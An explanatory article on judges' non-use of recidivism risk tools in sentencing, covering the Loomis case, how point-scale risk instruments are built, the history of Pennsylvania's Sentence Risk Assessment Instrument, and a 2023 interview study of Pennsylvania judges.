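# Judges' non-use of recidivism risk tools in sentencing: what interviews, surveys and court records show

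## How risk tools reach a sentencing judge, and what counts as not using them

A recidivism risk tool is a scoring formula that estimates a person's chance of committing another crime from recorded facts such as age and prior convictions. Researchers also call it an actuarial risk assessment instrument because it works much like an insurer's tables, placing a person in a group and giving the rate at which earlier members of that group reoffended. American parole boards have used such forecasts since about 1930, according to *The Use of Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Hyatt and Chanenson, 2016). The tools reached judges later. Virginia built one into its sentencing system statewide in 2002, and *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states where judges received risk scores during sentencing.

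*Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on how Virginia's judges sentence, reports that states have made these scores advisory, so a judge may lawfully decline to follow one. A tool can therefore predict fairly well and appear in every case file without changing any sentence.

### One case from plea to sentence

The prosecution of Eric Loomis in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, shows how a risk score reaches a judge. It also led to the best-known appellate ruling on the use of these scores in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

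Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five counts. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other three but let the judge weigh them at sentencing.

The judge then ordered a pre-sentence report (PSI in American sources), an account of the defendant's background that a probation officer usually writes. This one had a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe, now Equivant, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had adopted it in 2012 to plan treatment and supervision. It draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The judge and Loomis saw a list of 21 questions with answers (such as twelve earlier arrests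 and five or more returns to custody while on parole) and a bar chart that rated his risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. Neither could see how the formula weighed the answers, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret.

The pre-sentence report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk scores. The judge then imposed two consecutive terms totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

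In many states the judge also has sentencing guidelines, which are published ranges of recommended sentences based mainly on the offence and the criminal record. A sentencing commission, a standing state agency, writes them. States differ in how binding the ranges are. In the Minnesota model, which dates from 1980, appellate courts can enforce them to a degree. In Virginia, as Hyatt and Chanenson describe it, a judge who leaves the range must write down a reason, but no higher court reviews the choice. Virginia's risk tool for nonviolent offenders is a worksheet in the guidelines packet. Staff add up points, compare the total with a threshold printed on the page, and copy the result onto the main form.

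"Receiving a risk score" can mean different things. A Wisconsin judge gets bar charts, a Virginia judge gets a recommendation, and a Pennsylvania judge gets only a short note on whether to seek more information. In some courts the judge doesn't see the score, but the probation officer who writes the pre-sentence report does.

### From a criminal record to a risk category

The makers of a risk tool take records from past years, note who reoffended within a set period, and look for recorded facts that correlate with reoffending, called risk factors. A risk factor must come before the reoffending but need not cause it.

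Next comes the weighting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk tools in court, give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool with nine factors. Its developers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that yields an odds ratio for each factor: the number by which the odds of the outcome multiply when the factor is present. They then rounded the ratios to whole numbers to make scoring easier. After that, scoring a new person is just addition:

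score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x records a fact about the person, and each w is the number of points that fact carries. In Pennsylvania's tool, a defendant under 21 gets five points for age, one over 49 gets none, and totals run from 0 to 18 (Pruss 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). Most tools now in use are simple point scales like this one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

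Finally, the makers set cutoffs, the scores at which a person passes from one risk category to the next. They have to decide whether a 20, 35 or 45 percent chance of reoffending counts as "high", because statistics cannot settle the question. Lowering the cutoff misses fewer people who will reoffend but labels more people high-risk who would not have. A judge who rejects a "high risk" label might therefore accept the estimated probability but disagree that it should count as high.

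There are also decent reasons to doubt the probability. Fazel and colleagues reviewed nine sentencing tools in 2022, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in studies of more than 500 people the tools' "area under the curve" ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. That figure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so random scores would give 0.5. The score also describes a group. Wisconsin's corrections department tells its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high on the COMPAS violence scale even with no violent offence on record. It expects staff to disagree with the computed score in about a tenth of cases.

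### Why judges may decline to follow the score

One reason to leave judges free to disregard risk tools is that the tools are only moderately accurate. Another is that sentencing involves more than prediction. At the pretrial stage, between arrest and trial, a judge decides on release, bail or detention. The person has not been convicted, so punishment is not a legitimate aim, and the judge mostly has to predict whether the person will return to court and whether they will commit a new crime in the meantime. After conviction, punishment for past conduct becomes a proper aim alongside rehabilitation, deterrence and public protection, and a risk score cannot help a judge decide what punishment that conduct deserves.

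This affects how to interpret a departure from the score. A pretrial judge who detains a low-scoring defendant probably thinks that the score understates the risk, or that even a low risk is too high. A sentencing judge who imprisons a low-scoring defendant may fully accept the forecast but think the crime deserves prison.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model legislation, wrote this freedom into its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code's sentencing articles. The provision (§ 6B.09(3) in the 2017 draft, now part of § 9.08) directs state sentencing commissions to develop tools that identify offenders who pose an unusually low risk to the public. When a tool identifies such a person, the judge has "discretion" to order a community penalty instead of prison or to shorten the prison term, so a judge who reads the low score and still chooses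 prison has complied with the provision.

Reitz and Klingele (2019), two of the revision's drafters, explain its reasoning in *Workable Limits on Mass Punishment*. The gravity of the offence and the offender's blameworthiness set the outer limits of a sentence, and risk may count only within those limits. Reitz and Klingele trust forecasts of low risk more than forecasts of high risk, partly because people who will never commit another serious crime far outnumber those who will, which makes them easier to identify. They also want risk argued at sentencing rather than before a parole board, because a defendant at sentencing has a lawyer and can contest the score. Under a scheme like this, a judge who ignores the tool mostly gives up a chance to be lenient.

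Wisconsin's rule that risk scores are advisory came from a constitutional challenge. Loomis argued that the COMPAS score had denied him due process because its workings were secret, it relied on group data, and it took account of gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use the tool. They may consider a score when diverting low-risk people from prison, when judging whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and when setting the conditions of that supervision, but the score may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe a sentence should be, a limit that follows a 2011 guide for judges from the National Center for State Courts. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the pre-sentence report must warn in writing,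 among other things, that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing and had not yet been validated on a Wisconsin population.

These rules are not easy to apply together. Diverting a low-risk person from prison is a decision about incarceration, and the court did little to explain how a judge should separate the permitted use from the forbidden one. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurring opinion that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

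Some legislatures go further and require judges to consider risk results. Kentucky does, and so does Washington where a report is available. But these laws are very hard to enforce because the considering happens in the judge's head, so judges can in practice ignore the score.

### Four kinds of non-use

Non-use means that the tool's output plays no part in the decision it was meant to inform. People apply the word to four different situations, each of which would leave different evidence.

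| What happens | Trace in an interview | Trace in court records |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does not know the tool exists | The judge cannot describe it, or mistakes it for some other form | Nobody mentions it at the hearing, and sentences track the score only as far as the offence and criminal record would explain |
| The judge knows of the tool but does not read its output | The judge admits this, perhaps with a reason | The same silence and the same pattern of sentences |
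| The judge reads the output and decides otherwise | The judge can recall such cases and explain them | The sentence departs from the recommendation, sometimes with a written reason |
| The judge cites the output only to justify a decision already made | The judge calls the score a confirmation, or does not notice the habit | The transcript mentions the score and the sentence agrees with it, exactly as if the judge had used it |

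Court records don't show whether a judge who didn't use a risk tool was unaware of it or indifferent to it. Someone has to ask the judge, who may be reluctant to admit not knowing about a form the state has supplied for years. Sentencing contrary to the score is a borderline case. A judge who takes a low score seriously but decides that the gravity of the crime outweighs it has, strictly speaking, used the tool. A judge who glances at the score and gives it no weight has not used it, though the sentence on file may be identical.

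Justification after the fact is the hardest to detect, as the Loomis case illustrates. At sentencing, the judge named the risk scores among the reasons for refusing probation, which looks like use. At a later hearing on a challenge to the sentence, the same judge said that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, found that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight", and upheld the sentence partly for that reason. The judge may well have been right that the scores made no difference. But judges have a reason to say so if it makes a sentence safer on appeal, so such statements deserve some caution as evidence of non-use.

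Hyatt and Chanenson heard that some Arizona judges cite low scores to justify lighter sentences. They also mention a judge in a large suburban county who remarked on a high score during a hearing, though nobody could tell what effect it had on the sentence. They add that when the probation officer knows the score and the judge does not, the score may still influence the pre-sentence report. The judge could then honestly say that no risk tool had played a part, even though one had helped shape the advice the judge followed.

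Researchers who work with sentencing data usually report an adherence rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation for whatever reason. A judge can therefore have a middling adherence rate without ever using the tool. Suppose a judge never opens the risk worksheet and gives 40 of every 100 eligible defendants an alternative sentence, such as probation or treatment instead of the prison or jail term that the guidelines recommend. If those 40 are spread evenly across the range of scores, the judge's decisions will match 40 percent of the tool's recommendations for leniency. The real figure would probably be higher, because people with low scores tend to have short criminal records, and judges are more lenient with such people anyway.

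### The assumption that judges follow the score

Much of the argument over risk tools overlooks whether judges use them. Supporters expected the tools to keep low-risk people out of prison. Virginia's sentencing commission, for instance, set the cutoff on its nonviolent tool to divert a quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders if judges consistently followed it. In the best-known criticism of the scores, Angwin and colleagues obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that the formula wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputes the analysis. Whoever is right, a false "high risk" label lengthens a sentence only if a judge acts on it, and error rates don't measure how often that happens.

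Pruss finds the same gap in the scholarly literature, where many studies assume without evidence that officials rely uncritically on predictive tools. Before Pennsylvania put its tool into service, the state commissioned an outside audit, which based its projections on all judges using the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This could be because many judges set the scores aside, or because judges read them carefully and mostly agreed with them already.

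## The Pennsylvania instrument: what the official record shows

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument gave judges little to follow or disregard. It took ten years to reach the courts, and by then the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, had removed the score and the risk category from the form that judges see. All that remained was a note on some forms recommending that the judge get more information. The statute, the regulations and the Commission's published drafts show how this happened and how many people had to act before the note could affect a sentence.

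### Five proposals in ten years

The tool began with Act 95 of 2010. According to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019), lawmakers wanted to curb a rising prison population by finding other punishments for offenders who posed no threat to public safety. Under the act, now codified in Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*, the Commission "shall adopt" a risk tool to help courts choose a sentence, but the act does not clearly require judges to use it. A court "may use" the tool to decide whether to order a pre-sentence report, and the tool "may be an aide" in picking candidates for alternative sentences.

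The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published drafts in April 2015, April 2017, April 2018, November 2018 and July 2019, and held 19 public hearings on them. The third draft, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), was far more ambitious than the tool judges eventually received. It had ten scoring scales. Nine, matched to the seriousness of the current offence, estimated the chance of any new arrest or of a return to state prison for breaking the rules of supervision. The tenth estimated the chance of a crime against a person. Software would have turned the results into a risk summary that the judge would have had to consider. This duty would have applied first to felony cases after a trial or an open plea (a plea with no agreed sentence), and a year later to nearly everyone except people convicted mainly of drunk driving.

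Even this draft gave the score a fairly small role. The Commission wanted judges to order a fuller report on anyone whose risk was unusually high or low, but not to treat the score as a reason for a harsher or milder sentence. It expected to adopt the draft on June 14, 2018, but published another in November instead.

### What the testimony changed

Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, which Pruss describes as overwhelmingly negative. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) groups the concerns under procedural fairness, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. Some objections led to major changes in the tool, but the changes did not always make it more useful to judges.

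The AI Now Institute (2019), testifying jointly with a center at New York University's law school, argued that a criminal record partly stands in for race because police arrest Black people more often for crimes that people of all races commit at similar rates. As concessions, the Commission dropped the defendant's county as a risk factor and stopped counting an arrest as reoffending unless a conviction followed, but it kept prior convictions in the formula. In the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, the Commission reports that the tool is about equally accurate across races and that any error favors Black defendants, whose risk it somewhat underestimates. That probably doesn't settle the dispute, because the Commission checked its predictions against later convictions, and the check is skewed if policing skews who gets convicted.

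A second group of objections concerned labels. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's House of Delegates voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the tool, but the association also suggested a way to keep it. The association argued that judges did not need to see the risk result if the goal was to give them more pre-sentence reports. The state could amend its rules of criminal procedure so that county probation offices prepared the reports on their own initiative, and could forbid the lawyers to reveal the result.

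The Commission adopted half of this idea. It hid the score and the category from judges but let them decide whether to order a report. This meant that, unlike under the association's scheme, a report might not be written if the judge wasn't interested.

Pruss quotes probation officers' complaint that the tool was "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources". The AI Now Institute, which opposed the tool, warned that without full funding the reports would almost certainly go unfinished. In its fifth draft, the Commission asked the public whether the tool's introduction should depend on funding. Pruss reports that probation departments got no extra resources in the end.

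The wording of the note changed too. In the fifth draft, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the note would have read "RNR Report Recommended". RNR stands for risk, needs and responsivity, an approach that matches supervision to a person's risk, and treatment to the problems behind the offending and to the person's abilities and motivation. Most county probation offices already assessed risk and needs, mainly to sort their caseloads, and the Commission hoped to have some of that work done before sentencing. The AI Now Institute objected that a tool built for managing caseloads might weigh the wrong factors for a sentence. The final note reads "Additional Information Recommended", and the regulation disavows the use at sentencing of county tools that were not designed for that purpose. These changes answered the objection, but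 the note no longer named a document for the judge to request.

### The Carnegie Mellon review

In December 2018 the Commission asked Carnegie Mellon University for an outside review. A team of master's students conducted it using the Commission's own data and reported in May 2019 with four recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Use the general risk scale only to identify low-risk people | Rejected it and kept both the low and the high category |
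| Drop the separate scale for crimes against a person | Accepted it |
| Raise the cutoff for high risk from 10 points to 12 | Accepted it, with misgivings |
| Stop counting gender | Rejected it |

The first recommendation came from the students' doubts about the high-risk label. Of the people they classed as high-risk, 48 percent did not reoffend, while only 16 percent of those they classed as low-risk reoffended. The Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review's *Pennsylvania’s Proposed, Questionably Constitutional, Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) repeated critics' charge that the tool did no better than a coin flip at picking out high-risk defendants.

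The Commission answered with figures for 45,852 people, split by score into two nearly equal halves. In the higher half 52 percent reoffended, compared with 15 percent in the lower half. The coin-flip comparison is a bit unfair, since only about a third of the whole group reoffended and a randomly chosen half would have had roughly the same rate. Still, 52 percent is a weak basis for calling someone high-risk. The Commission preferred to cite the share of reoffenders who came from the higher half, which was 77 percent. That figure helps evaluate the tool as a whole, but a judge sentencing one defendant needs to know how often people with that defendant's label reoffend. None of these percentages describes the categories in the final tool, which divide people very differently.

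Raising the upper cutoff to 12 shrank the high-risk category from about 16 percent of people to less than 5 percent, so judges would see the note less often. The Commission had originally set its cutoffs one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above and below the average, which put about 16 percent of people in each of the outer categories. It liked this method because it avoided a political argument over how many false alarms to accept. It had that argument when it raised the upper cutoff, and chose fewer false alarms.

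The Commission found that men reoffended more often than women (35 percent against 26) and that removing the one point for being male would mainly hurt women. Under the cutoffs at the time, the share of women classed as low risk would have fallen from 30.5 to 17.3 percent, and the share classed as high risk would have risen from 7.9 to 14 percent. The results for men would not have changed. Rachel López, a law professor on the Commission, was the only member to object. She said the Pennsylvania constitution forbids distinctions by gender, according to minutes quoted in the Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review.

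The Commission approved the tool by seven votes to two on September 5, 2019, and the Pennsylvania Bulletin (2019) published the adopted text later that month. The legislature could still have rejected it by resolution. A bill in the Pennsylvania General Assembly, *HB1799* (2019), would have removed the risk tool from the list of things the Commission publishes, but the mandate remained in place. The Commission set aside the first half of 2020 for training, and courts began using the tool on July 1, 2020, a few months into the pandemic.

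### From points to a note on a form

The final tool has one scale. The Commission built it from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, following each of them for three years. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* lists seven factors:

- age
- gender
- number of prior convictions
- types of offence in those prior convictions
- type of offence in the current conviction
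- whether there is more than one current conviction
- any juvenile adjudication (a juvenile court's finding that the person committed an offence)

On the tool's 18-point scale, a score below 5 counts as low risk, 5 to 11 as typical and 12 or more as high. The Commission estimates that about 18 percent of people score as low risk, 78 percent as typical and 4 percent as high.

A hypothetical man of 20 convicted of a drug felony gets six points for his age and sex, five for being under 21 and one for being male. The other five factors, which cover his record and the current offence, determine how many more he gets. The table compares him with a man of 50 who has the same record and offence, once with those five factors adding three points and once with them adding six.

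| Defendant | Age | Gender | Record and offence (supposed) | Total | Category | Note on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 20 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Typical | NA |
| Man of 50 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Low | Additional Information |
| Man of 20 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | High | Additional Information |
| Man of 50 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | Typical | NA |

The judge sees only the last column, which Pruss describes as a small text box that reads "Additional Information" for both low and high scorers and "NA" for everyone else. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the form gives no information about the risk category. Some readers of the new rules missed this, including Asli Bashir, who warned that the tool "informs judges of the defendant's risk classification before sentencing" in *Pennsylvania’s Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, an essay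 The Regulatory Review published after the tool came into use.

A judge could often guess the classification, though. About 22 percent of people get the note, including 18 percent who are classified as low risk, so a judge who assumed that a flagged defendant had a low score would be right about four times in five. The judge could usually check that guess against the defendant's age and record. The Commission also publishes the points scale, so anyone can work out the total.

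A defendant under 21 scores at least five points, the bottom of the typical range, and so cannot count as low-risk, however clean their record. A 20-year-old first offender will therefore usually be marked "NA". Yet Rule 702 of the state's criminal procedure rules requires a judge who skips the pre-sentence report to give a reason on the record if the defendant is under 21 or a first offender, so the rule and the tool single out different defendants.

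### What "shall use" requires

The regulation is worded more strictly than the statute. Since July 2020, under the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, the court "shall use" the tool to identify cases that call for additional information. But the tool is part of the software that courts must already use to prepare their guideline forms, and the software automatically adds a note to those cases. So a court complies when someone prepares the form, whether or not the judge looks at it.

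The judge must also consider any additional information that someone provides before sentencing the defendant, and in flagged cases must record on the form whether the court received and considered any. The regulation does not require the judge to ask for this information. The Pennsylvania Code calls the recommendation to obtain it "advisory", like the sentencing guidelines. A judge could therefore comply fully with the regulation without the tool ever influencing a sentence.

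On a plain reading of the final rules, the software also flags negotiated pleas, in which the lawyers have agreed on a sentence or a range. Pruss describes the tool as applying after open pleas and trials, and the fifth draft excluded negotiated pleas, but the final list of exclusions does not include them. The note can do little good in negotiated cases, because a judge who is about to approve an agreed sentence has little reason to delay it for a report.

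### How the note could change a sentence

The Commission expected the tool to work indirectly. The note would lead the judge to order a pre-sentence report, and the report would lead the judge to a better-fitting sentence, sometimes an alternative one. This process could fail at several points.

The note makes a difference only if a judge who would not otherwise have ordered a pre-sentence report notices it, understands it and decides that a report is worth the wait. Most of the judges Pruss interviewed ignored it. The Commission found that judges ordered pre-sentence reports in fewer than a third of all cases, even though Rule 702 requires them to give reasons when they skip one for a young defendant, a first offender or anyone facing a possible year or more of incarceration. An advisory note seems unlikely to persuade judges who skip reports even when they have to explain why.

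Next, a probation officer has to write the report. The Commission estimated that its fifth draft would flag about 9,750 cases a year. It also estimated that counties that already assessed people on probation would have only 11 percent more work if they did those assessments before sentencing instead of after. The regulation "encourages" courts to set up procedures but does not require counties to make this change. The information goes to the judge "if prepared", under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument procedures*.

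A finished report also has to contain information relevant to the choice of sentence. The Commission found that the quality of reports varied by county and that they rarely covered the problems behind a person's offending or the treatment that might suit them. Those details would probably be the most useful part of a report for a judge deciding between jail and a drug program.

Finally, the report has to change the judge's decision in the direction lawmakers wanted. Of the 9,750 cases, only about 1,000 had ended in a state prison sentence. In the rest, a report could at most alter a county jail term, a treatment order or the conditions of supervision. A report could also lead to a harsher sentence. The Commission "expressly disavows" using the tool to increase punishment, but a report on a high-scoring defendant may well contain unfavorable information, and the judge is free to act on it.

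### Checks on the tool since 2020

The mandate is still law in the 2026 edition of the Pennsylvania Statutes, and the regulations kept the instrument in force at the start of 2025. The regulations required the Commission, after the first year of use, to analyze the instrument's impact and publish information on sentencing patterns and racial effects. They also require the Commission to revalidate the instrument every three years.

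The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing lists a report titled *Revalidation of Pennsylvania's Sentencing Risk Assessment Instrument (SRAI)* among its publications. Revalidating a risk tool ordinarily means testing whether people with higher scores still reoffend more often than people with lower scores. Pennsylvania needs that test because its formula is based on people sentenced two decades ago, but the test cannot show whether judges act on the note.

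The Commission's duty to study the instrument's impact is more relevant to whether judges use it, and Pruss cites an early analysis in which the Commission found no effect on sentencing. The Commission has the data for such studies because courts send it every guideline form electronically, including the entry on whether the judge received and considered additional information. But that entry doesn't show whether the note led the judge to order a pre-sentence report, since a judge who always orders one would fill it in the same way.

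## Interviews with Pennsylvania judges

For her 2023 study, Dasha Pruss asked 15 judges whether they read the note on the guideline form. Two said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected a decision to order a pre-sentence report.

### How Pruss ran the study

Pruss tried to recruit 86 criminal court judges through emails, letters and follow-up phone calls. She also asked the judges she interviewed to refer her to colleagues, a method called snowball sampling. Fifteen judges, or 17 percent, took part. Five sat in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and two each in Dauphin, Delaware and York counties. She looked for judges who varied in age, sex, race, politics, experience and attitude to risk tools, and the group was fairly varied. It included eight men and seven women, and seven Democrats and four Republicans.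 Eleven judges were white and three were Black. About two-thirds had served five to 20 years.

She also spoke less formally with three probation officers and four current or former members of the Commission's staff. With the 15 judges, that makes 22 people, though the abstract gives 23. In the table of judges' characteristics, the answers on years of service add up to 16 and those on politics to 14. The paper doesn't explain these discrepancies. They don't undermine the main result, but in a group of 15, miscounting one judge changes a percentage by almost seven points.

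Before the interviews, Pruss hired two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a community group that campaigns against life sentences without parole. One had been in prison, and the other supports prisoners and their families. She paid them $40 an hour to help her decide on the research questions and comment on a draft of the interview guide. One of them feared that the tool would make judges more likely to overlook the humanity and circumstances of the people they sentence. Pruss then added questions about judges' own concerns and about the personal factors they weigh.

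Pruss's interviews with the judges were semi-structured, so she worked from a list of topics but could follow up on whatever came up. They lasted from 30 minutes to two hours, with a median of 50 minutes, and she interviewed three judges a second time. The interview guide starts with the judge's career and ordinary sentencing practice, including when the judge orders a pre-sentence report. It then covers how the judge first heard of the tool, what training they had, where they see its result and whether they usually take note of it. Next are questions about actual cases, such as a flagged case in which the judge ordered a report, one in which the judge did not, and a case in which the tool changed the sentence. The guide ends with the judge's opinions about risk tools in general.

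Asking judges for cases was sensible because anyone can say they take a recommendation into account, but a judge who does should be able to describe an example. Asking where the result appears was an even simpler test, since a judge who doesn't know has probably not been reading it.

Pruss transcribed the recordings with software, checked each transcript two or three times and listened to the recordings twice more. She then coded the interviews, labeling passages by the idea they expressed, and revised the labels as new interviews came in. She says she looked for evidence against her emerging conclusions. She also used member checks, asking participants whether they recognized her interpretations. She had other kinds of evidence for comparison (triangulation): the interviews with probation officers and Commission staff, visits to the Philadelphia and Allegheny courthouses, the public testimony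 and recordings of the Commission's meetings.

She published the interview guide and the list of codes, but not how many judges each code applied to. The figures below come from statements in different parts of her text, and some are approximate.

| What judges reported or revealed | Judges out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Regularly consulted the tool | 2 |
| Described a decision on a report that the tool had changed | 0 |
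| Had at least one mistaken belief about the tool | 13 |
| Called it "useless" or "worthless" | 5 |
| Found pre-sentence reports themselves unhelpful | Nearly half |
| Would have preferred different information | Over half |
| Worried that the tool ignores a defendant's humanity | Roughly half |
| Remarked that judges dislike being told what to do | 9 |
| Considered their own sentencing better than other judges' | 7 |
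| Actively supported other risk tools | 4 |

### A note about a report that judges didn't want

The judges gave different reasons for ignoring the tool, and most gave more than one. The most common was that it didn't help them. One judge called it "not … particularly, um... helpful", and others described it more rudely.

The judges' habits in ordering reports explain much of this. Some ordered a pre-sentence report in every case that went to trial, some only in the more serious trial cases, and some almost never. None wanted to change, so a note recommending a report made no difference to them.

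Nearly half the judges did not find the reports themselves useful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports mostly contain facts that a judge can get by talking to the defendant. Some reports elsewhere include a detailed assessment of risk and needs, and in one county the probation officer also recommends a sentence. Yet judges who received these fuller reports also said that the reports didn't dramatically change their minds. The main exception was when a defendant's criminal record was old, or "stale", because a report on what the person had done since might justify a sentence below the guidelines. The judges were therefore objecting partly to the tool and partly to the reports it directed them to, and a more accurate formula would not have resolved either objection.

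### Judges who could not find the note

Many judges did not know what the tool did or where to look for it. One had wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the guideline form, which one called "the world's least user-friendly form". Another did not believe their county used a risk tool at sentencing and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

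Some judges wrongly thought that the tool showed them a risk score, some that it covered drunk-driving cases, and some that they had to do something to produce the result. Many judges and probation officers told Pruss that the Commission had publicized the tool poorly, and Commission staff said that the pandemic had derailed their information campaign.

The pandemic may be only part of the explanation. One judge mentioned during a video call with Pruss that they were attending an online training session for judges at the same time. A chief probation officer admitted that the department had done little to explain even the risk assessments already in its reports, and said many judges did not understand how such information applied to their work.

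Pruss says that the two reasons, thinking the tool useless and not knowing about it, often overlapped, but does not say in how many judges. The five who called the tool useless or worthless may therefore include some who had tried it and given up and others who had never noticed it. A judge who had to ask where the note appears cannot have stopped reading it because it was useless, and may have formed that opinion during the interview, after Pruss explained what the tool did.

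### Doubts about numbers, bias and outside advice

Roughly half the judges worried, as the consultant did, that a formula would overlook the individual defendant. One objected to "having a formula that takes away my ability to see the humanity" of defendants. Another said that "cookie cutter justice doesn't work". These judges wanted to know how someone had come to commit the crime, and they saw no way to express that as a number.

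Most judges also said that, except for sex crimes, the overall chance of reoffending was not central to their sentences. They cared more about whether the person had a job, used drugs or was escalating toward violence. A judge who looks for escalation is also making a prediction, but about how serious the next crime might be. Pennsylvania's tool doesn't predict this, because its single scale treats a reconviction for theft the same as one for assault. This makes the judges' complaint about what the tool measures reasonable, even if its predictions are accurate.

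Bias was the second most common concern about risk tools in general. A judge who identified as Black asked who was interpreting the figures and said, "You can say anything with statistics." Another had read the Carnegie Mellon review and feared that the less accurate high-risk category would harm minorities, whose higher arrest rates might reflect race rather than crime. Two thought it unfair to count youth against a defendant, because police are more likely to stop minorities when they are young. But one judge accepted that no tool could be free of bias and still thought a tool was "better than individuals". Another said critics had deliberately distorted risk tools to make them look racist.

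A third group of objections came from judges' confidence in their own experience. One said within the first ten seconds of the interview that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Many said that a risk tool might help newer judges but that experienced ones didn't need it. Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, but each made an exception for themselves. Some judges, particularly in Philadelphia, also resented the sentencing guidelines. But nearly all the judges said they complied with the guidelines, which constrain a sentence far more than a note suggesting more information. Pride in their own judgment can therefore hardly be the only reason they ignored the note.

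Pruss treats all these doubts as secondary because distrust of the tool's predictions tended to come up late, once she had begun to probe for concerns. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, since her interview guide puts the questions about risk tools in general at the end. Better evidence is that all but two of the doubters also spoke in favor of data and science elsewhere in their interviews. One judge who worried about racial bias nevertheless said of risk assessment, "This … is science, so we need to use it."

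### Eight more weeks in jail

One objection was that following the note could keep defendants in jail longer. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or longer, depending on the county, and a defendant who has not made bail may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone for "8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so".

This may be the best reason any of the judges gave. Most flagged defendants are low-risk, and low-risk defendants often face short sentences anyway. For someone facing a month or two in a county jail, waiting for a report could add more jail time than the report could save. But the objection does not apply to people who are free while awaiting sentencing. Pruss also does not report how many judges had thought of it before she interviewed them.

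Another judge pointed out that colleagues know the note comes from a risk tool, and said that seeing it may raise "some concern about how dangerous the defendant is". A judge who takes the note as a sign of danger will usually be wrong. The remark suggests that hiding the risk category could hurt low-risk defendants, because judges may assume they are high-risk. Pruss's interview guide included a question about whether judges inferred the risk level from the note, but she does not report any judge saying that such a guess had changed a sentence.

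Probation officers had their own reasons to hope judges would ignore the note. One had feared "a flood of cases" that the department could not have handled, and was relieved that it had not come. Another called the tool an unfunded mandate and worried that it would slow an already backlogged process.

### Supporters of risk tools who ignored this one

Four of the 15 judges were knowledgeable and outspoken supporters of risk assessment and of the Commission's other work. Only one of the four said they regularly used the tool, and that judge added that it had never changed their decisions on reports. This suggests that dislike of algorithms was not the main obstacle to its use.

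Some supporters of risk tools thought they should be used at other stages, such as the preliminary arraignment soon after arrest. Others worked in counties where the probation department already carries out a much more detailed assessment, ORAS, which was developed in Ohio, and includes it in the pre-sentence report. A self-described "cheerleader" for risk tools liked the Commission's tool but preferred the county's own because "it's shinier and faster". Two of the three probation officers agreed.

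The comparison involves only four judges, but it is better evidence of motives than the general complaints are, because these judges did not object to risk tools in principle. They had, or thought they had, a better tool in the Ohio assessment. That assessment may still not have changed sentences in their courts, since judges said that even the fuller reports rarely did.

A small majority of the 15 judges supported risk tools in some role, and more than half wanted other information at sentencing, though their requests varied. Some asked for a full assessment of risk and needs, and one wanted to see how the tool reached its result ("Show me the math"). Another wanted the form to say only high, moderate or low. One wanted to hear only about low-risk defendants and another only about high-risk ones. Several of these requests were for things the Commission had removed after public protest.

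Judges also asked how different sentences affect reoffending. Pruss's later summary of the study gives the example of which interventions work best in cases involving drug use. No version of Pennsylvania's tool could have answered that, because a judge choosing between jail and treatment needs to know how much each would change the likelihood of reoffending. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar people who received different sentences, which is much harder than building a points scale.

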